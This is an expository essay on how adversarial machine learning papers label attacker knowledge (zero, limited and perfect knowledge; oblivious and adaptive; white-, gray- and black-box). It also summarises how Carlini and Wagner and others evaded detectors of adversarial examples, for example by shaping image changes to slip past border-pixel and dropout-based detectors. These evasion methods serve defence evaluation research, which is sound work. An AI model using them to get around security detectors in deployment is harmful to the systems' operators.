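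Suppose the university adds a program to the toy spam filter that rejects any message with a misspelled word. Two spammers know exactly the same things about the filter, including its weights, but only one knows about the program. Each wants to send "free prize" and can make two edits. The spammer who doesn't know about the program starts by misspelling "free", because that lowers the score most, and the program rejects the message. The other spammer adds "meeting" and "thesis" instead. This message scores 1.0, which is higher than the first spammer's score but still below the threshold of 1.2, and it contains no misspellings.

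This scheme hardly distinguishes attackers by their knowledge of F. The zero-knowledge attacker already has F. The limited-knowledge attacker also has it if F and D are separate models, because Carlini and Wagner wanted to measure how much security the detector adds.

### What came from the 2013 paper

Carlini and Wagner introduce their three attackers with the words "As done in Biggio et al.", citing the 2013 paper on evasion attacks at test time. But Biggio and colleagues define only two attackers there, one with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge. Their target is a single classifier with no second program protecting it, and neither attacker is unaware of a defence.

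The credit is still partly deserved. Carlini and Wagner adopted two of the names and the practice of testing a system against attackers who know different amounts about it. Their limited-knowledge attacker closely resembles the one from 2013, but has to train a copy of the detector. They added the attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists.

"Zero" was a natural name for the bottom of a scale that already had "perfect" and "limited", but the scale now measured knowledge of something else. In April 2017, the Cagliari group's *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* still used perfect and limited knowledge to describe what an attacker knows about the classifier. Biggio and Roli added zero knowledge to that scale in December, so two groups had extended the same pair of terms differently within a year.

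### The same attackers under both schemes

| Attacker | Carlini and Wagner | Biggio and Roli |
|---|---|---|
| Has F's weights but doesn't know that D exists | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge of F, if the attacker also has its training data |
| Can only send queries | No category | Zero knowledge |
| Knows the defence but has to retrain a copy of it | Limited knowledge | Limited knowledge with surrogate data |

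Carlini and Wagner's scheme has no category for an attacker who can only send queries, because even their zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier F. To place an attacker in their scheme, we would also need to know whether the attacker is aware of the detector D. The two schemes agree about the attacker who retrains a copy, since both definitions come from the 2013 definition of limited knowledge, but they agree only about the detector, because Carlini and Wagner's attacker may have the real F.

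The first attacker's label in the right-hand column depends on what we count as the target. If the target is F and D together, the attacker doesn't have perfect knowledge of it. Putting hats on f and w would treat F as the attacker's estimate of a system that also contains D, but it would hide how this attacker differs from one who knows they are guessing. An attacker who knows this can allow for being wrong, for example by looking for an attack that works on several possible targets, as the 2013 paper on clustering proposed. An attacker who has never heard of D has no reason to do this, because they are as certain about the target as one with perfect knowledge, even though they are wrong.

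An oblivious attacker is unaware of the defence, while an adaptive attacker designs the attack around it. Carlini and Wagner's scheme separates these two, whereas Biggio and Roli's classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. The distinctions are independent. A spammer who can read every weight in the toy filter may not know about the spelling check. Another who can only send test messages may have heard about the check and can adapt by spelling everything correctly.

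*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends that papers also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An oblivious attacker has in effect moved first, and the defender has then added something the attack doesn't account for. Dalvi and colleagues tested their adapted spam filter this way in 2004. In the terms used in 2017, their spammer had perfect knowledge of the old classifier and zero knowledge of the defence.

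### How much awareness helps

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. One method came from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* by Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017). They trained a network to put adversarial examples into an extra class, and reported that the network detected more than 80% of these examples on two of three datasets.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence for a network that reads handwritten digits. They measured the size of each change as the straight-line distance between the original image and the altered one:

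| Attacker | Success rate | Average change with the defence | Average change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | About 0.75% | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Limited knowledge | 98% | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The defence detected 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's attacks, and the network correctly labelled half of the rest. The defence stopped none of the attacks by an attacker with perfect knowledge, and made the necessary changes only 10% larger. The limited-knowledge attacker had to make much larger changes, mainly because the attack had to work on a network the attacker couldn't see, and the defence added only 4%.

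The 98.5% figure also favours the defence, because Carlini and Wagner trained the defence on examples of the same attack they used in the test. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote to their paper acknowledging that such attacks defeat their approach, though they require more computation.

Another detector shows why awareness can help attackers so much. Images of handwritten digits almost always have blank borders, but typical attacks alter the border pixels slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel designed a detector that picked up this difference. Carlini and Wagner evaded it by changing the images only in the directions in which real digits vary most, which leaves the borders almost untouched. An attacker who knows how the detector works can easily restrict the changes this way, but an oblivious attacker has no reason to.

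An attacker who knows about a defence may still attack it badly. One of the ten methods switches off random parts of the network, repeats the classification several times and flags images that get inconsistent answers. It caught 75% of the zero-knowledge attacks on digits and 95% of those on small photographs. It still caught 60% of the altered images from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They then redesigned the attack without learning anything more about the detector, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make the attack harder, since the changes to the digits grew from 2.05 to 3.68, almost large enough for people to notice. But a researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have greatly overestimated the detector. The neural networks in the 2013 PDF experiment had looked safer than they were for a similar reason.

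This makes it hard to interpret cases where the gap between unaware and aware attackers looks small. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) reported that its detector had an area under the curve of 95–100% against unaware attackers. On handwritten digits, attackers with perfect knowledge either lowered this only to 87–96% or had to make very large changes. The detector may be hard to evade, or the researchers may have missed a better attack.

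The choice of attack also matters when the attacker is unaware of the defence. A detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of adversarial examples from two simple attacks that did not take it into account. Carlini and Wagner also tested the detector against their own stronger attack, again without adapting the attack to it. The best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

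### Is an oblivious attacker worth testing?

Carlini and Wagner use the zero-knowledge attacker as a first test that any detector should pass easily. A detector that fails it will also fail the harder tests, because an attacker who knows more can use the same attack. Six of the ten detectors they tested were significantly less effective than believed even against this attacker. A limited-knowledge test is informative only for a detector that stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one.

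Some researchers instead used a defence's success against an oblivious attacker as their main evidence that it was secure. In response, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), which Carlini co-wrote, states that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". It explains that the 2017 paper defined this attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker. Many published defences had already passed such a test, so passing it was no longer much of an achievement.

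*DAFAR* (2021) gives the main argument on the other side. It concentrates on attackers who have the network but don't know about the defence, because companies keep their products confidential and attackers rarely get all the details. This describes many attackers reasonably well on the day a defence goes into use, but it is a poor basis for a claim of security. Attackers need only learn that the defence exists, and repeated failures may suggest this to them. Parameters are also easier to keep secret than a whole method, especially one that its designers have published.

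### White, gray and black for the same attacker

Carlini and Wagner called their perfect-knowledge attack "white-box" and their limited-knowledge attack "black-box", but gave the zero-knowledge attack no such label. Later authors labelled it in different ways.

Liao and colleagues, whose defence was re-examined in 2018, called attacks by an unaware attacker "white-box" because the attacker has full access to the network. They acknowledged that Carlini and Wagner would call these attacks "oblivious". Dhaliwal and Shintre called an attacker with the same knowledge "grey-box", as did *DAFAR*. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) used "black-box" and noted that Carlini and Wagner had not categorised this case.

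"Black-box" is the most misleading of the three terms. Alam and colleagues' attacker prepares adversarial examples on the real, unprotected network. A reader who knows the term from Biggio and Roli would assume that this attacker had only queries or a copy to work with, and would think the attacker much weaker than it was. But the same reader might also assume that the attacker knew about the defence, and so overestimate it in that respect.

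Dhaliwal and Shintre's labels cause a different problem. They use "black-box" for the limited-knowledge attacker, who knows about the defence, and "grey-box" for the attacker who doesn't. A reader who expects darker shades to mean less knowledge will assume the reverse. Their limited-knowledge attacker also lacks the network's parameters, which Carlini and Wagner's often has.

*Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) combines the two schemes under the old names. It credits Carlini and Wagner with four attackers, although they defined three. Its zero-knowledge, or black-box, attacker is unaware of any defence. Its limited-knowledge attacker is also unaware of the defence but knows the network's architecture and parameters. In Carlini and Wagner's scheme, this second attacker would be classed as zero-knowledge, and a limited-knowledge attacker always knows about the defence.

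Papers also use different names for an attacker who knows the defence but not its parameters. *MagNet* (2017) calls this attacker "graybox", while Carlini and Wagner's paper, published the same month, uses "black-box". The MagNet defence uses one or more networks to detect adversarial examples and another to make suspicious images look more normal. The paper proposes preparing many versions of these networks so that the attacker can't predict which one will be in use. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had protected a spam filter in much the same way in 2008, with 100 sets of weights.

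MagNet's designers described a graybox attacker who knew everything except the parameters, but the attack they ran made no attempt to fool the detectors. In that respect, the test was easier for the defence than "graybox" suggests. The attack couldn't handle several networks making separate decisions, so the designers removed the detectors and attacked what was left. They also used only adversarial examples that barely crossed into the wrong class, because MagNet relies on its detectors to catch those that cross further.

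"Gray-box" has become the least precise of the three terms. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found three definitions in earlier papers on defences:

- The attacker knows the network's architecture, its data and the labels it returns, but neither its parameters nor the defence.
- The attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy, but not the parameters of either.
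- The attacker has the architecture and parameters, but is unaware of the defence.

The last two attackers are nearly opposites, since each has what the other lacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives a further meaning, in which a gray-box attacker uses access to the network to train a program that produces adversarial examples, and then no longer needs the network. This attacker is gray-box because of when they have access, and the definition doesn't mention defences.

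### Describing the model and the defence separately

Researchers noticed the confusion early. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* asks authors who write "black box" to specify how much access they allow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes papers for "overloading the same word" and proposes that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. This minimum excludes Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker, who has to estimate the algorithm. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has the network, but Carlini and his co-author rejected that attacker in 2018 for not knowing the defence. By these standards, neither kind of zero-knowledge test is enough to show that a defence is secure.

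The simplest remedy is to describe the attacker's knowledge of the model and of the defence separately. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) does this for a defence that processes images before several networks classify them. It specifies whether each attacker knows the networks' architecture and weights, and the defence's strategy and parameters. The "gray-box" attacker in the original SHIELD paper knew only the architecture. The later paper also considers attackers who have some of the networks, such as two out of four.

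*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) uses white-, gray- and black-box to describe what the attacker knows about the classifier, and perfect, limited and zero knowledge to describe what the attacker knows about the detector. This gives nine combinations. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker becomes a white-box attacker with zero knowledge of the detector. The attacker who can only send queries is a black-box attacker, but the author still has to state what that attacker knows about the detector.

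A single label can work if the paper defines it fully. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) tests a defence that depends on a secret key. Its gray-box attacker knows the architecture, the training data and how the defence works, but not the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defender relies on the secrecy of a key that is easy to replace. The attacker is adaptive despite lacking the most important piece of information.

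### Current usage

The guide by Vassilev and colleagues is meant to standardise these terms. The latest edition listed on its official page, NIST (2025), uses only white-box, gray-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and the definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which researchers explicitly track what the attacker knows about the defences. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between the two.

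Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker is therefore black-box in NIST's terms, and Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacker is white-box. The oblivious attacker who has the network is harder to classify. If full knowledge of the system includes its defences, this attacker must be gray-box, although none of NIST's gray-box examples mentions defences. An author who doesn't count the defence as part of the system could call the same attacker white-box, as Liao and colleagues did.

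The guide is also inconsistent about whether a white-box attacker knows the training data. Its general definition includes this knowledge, and one of its examples of a gray-box attacker has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Its chapter on evasion, however, describes a white-box attacker as one who fully knows the architecture and parameters. The perfect-knowledge attacker of 2013, who had the trained model but not its training data, is therefore gray-box by the first definition and white-box by the second.

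NIST is much clearer on how to test defences. It describes a history of defences that did well against weak attackers until stronger attackers broke them, and calls for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks. Besides Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors, it cites Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks.

In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study of Google's Magika, one attacker trained thousands of copies of the network to guess which parts of a file it reads. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, this attacker has limited knowledge.

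The older labels are still in use. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that MagNet works against advanced attacks "in both blackbox and graybox scenarios". *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses "black-box" for an attacker who is completely unaware of MagNet, whereas a reader who uses NIST's definitions would take the survey's "blackbox" to mean an attacker who knows little about the system. The 2018 paper also shows that a different attack gets past MagNet even when the attacker is unaware of it. Earlier work had already broken MagNet, but with an attacker who knew which defence was in use.
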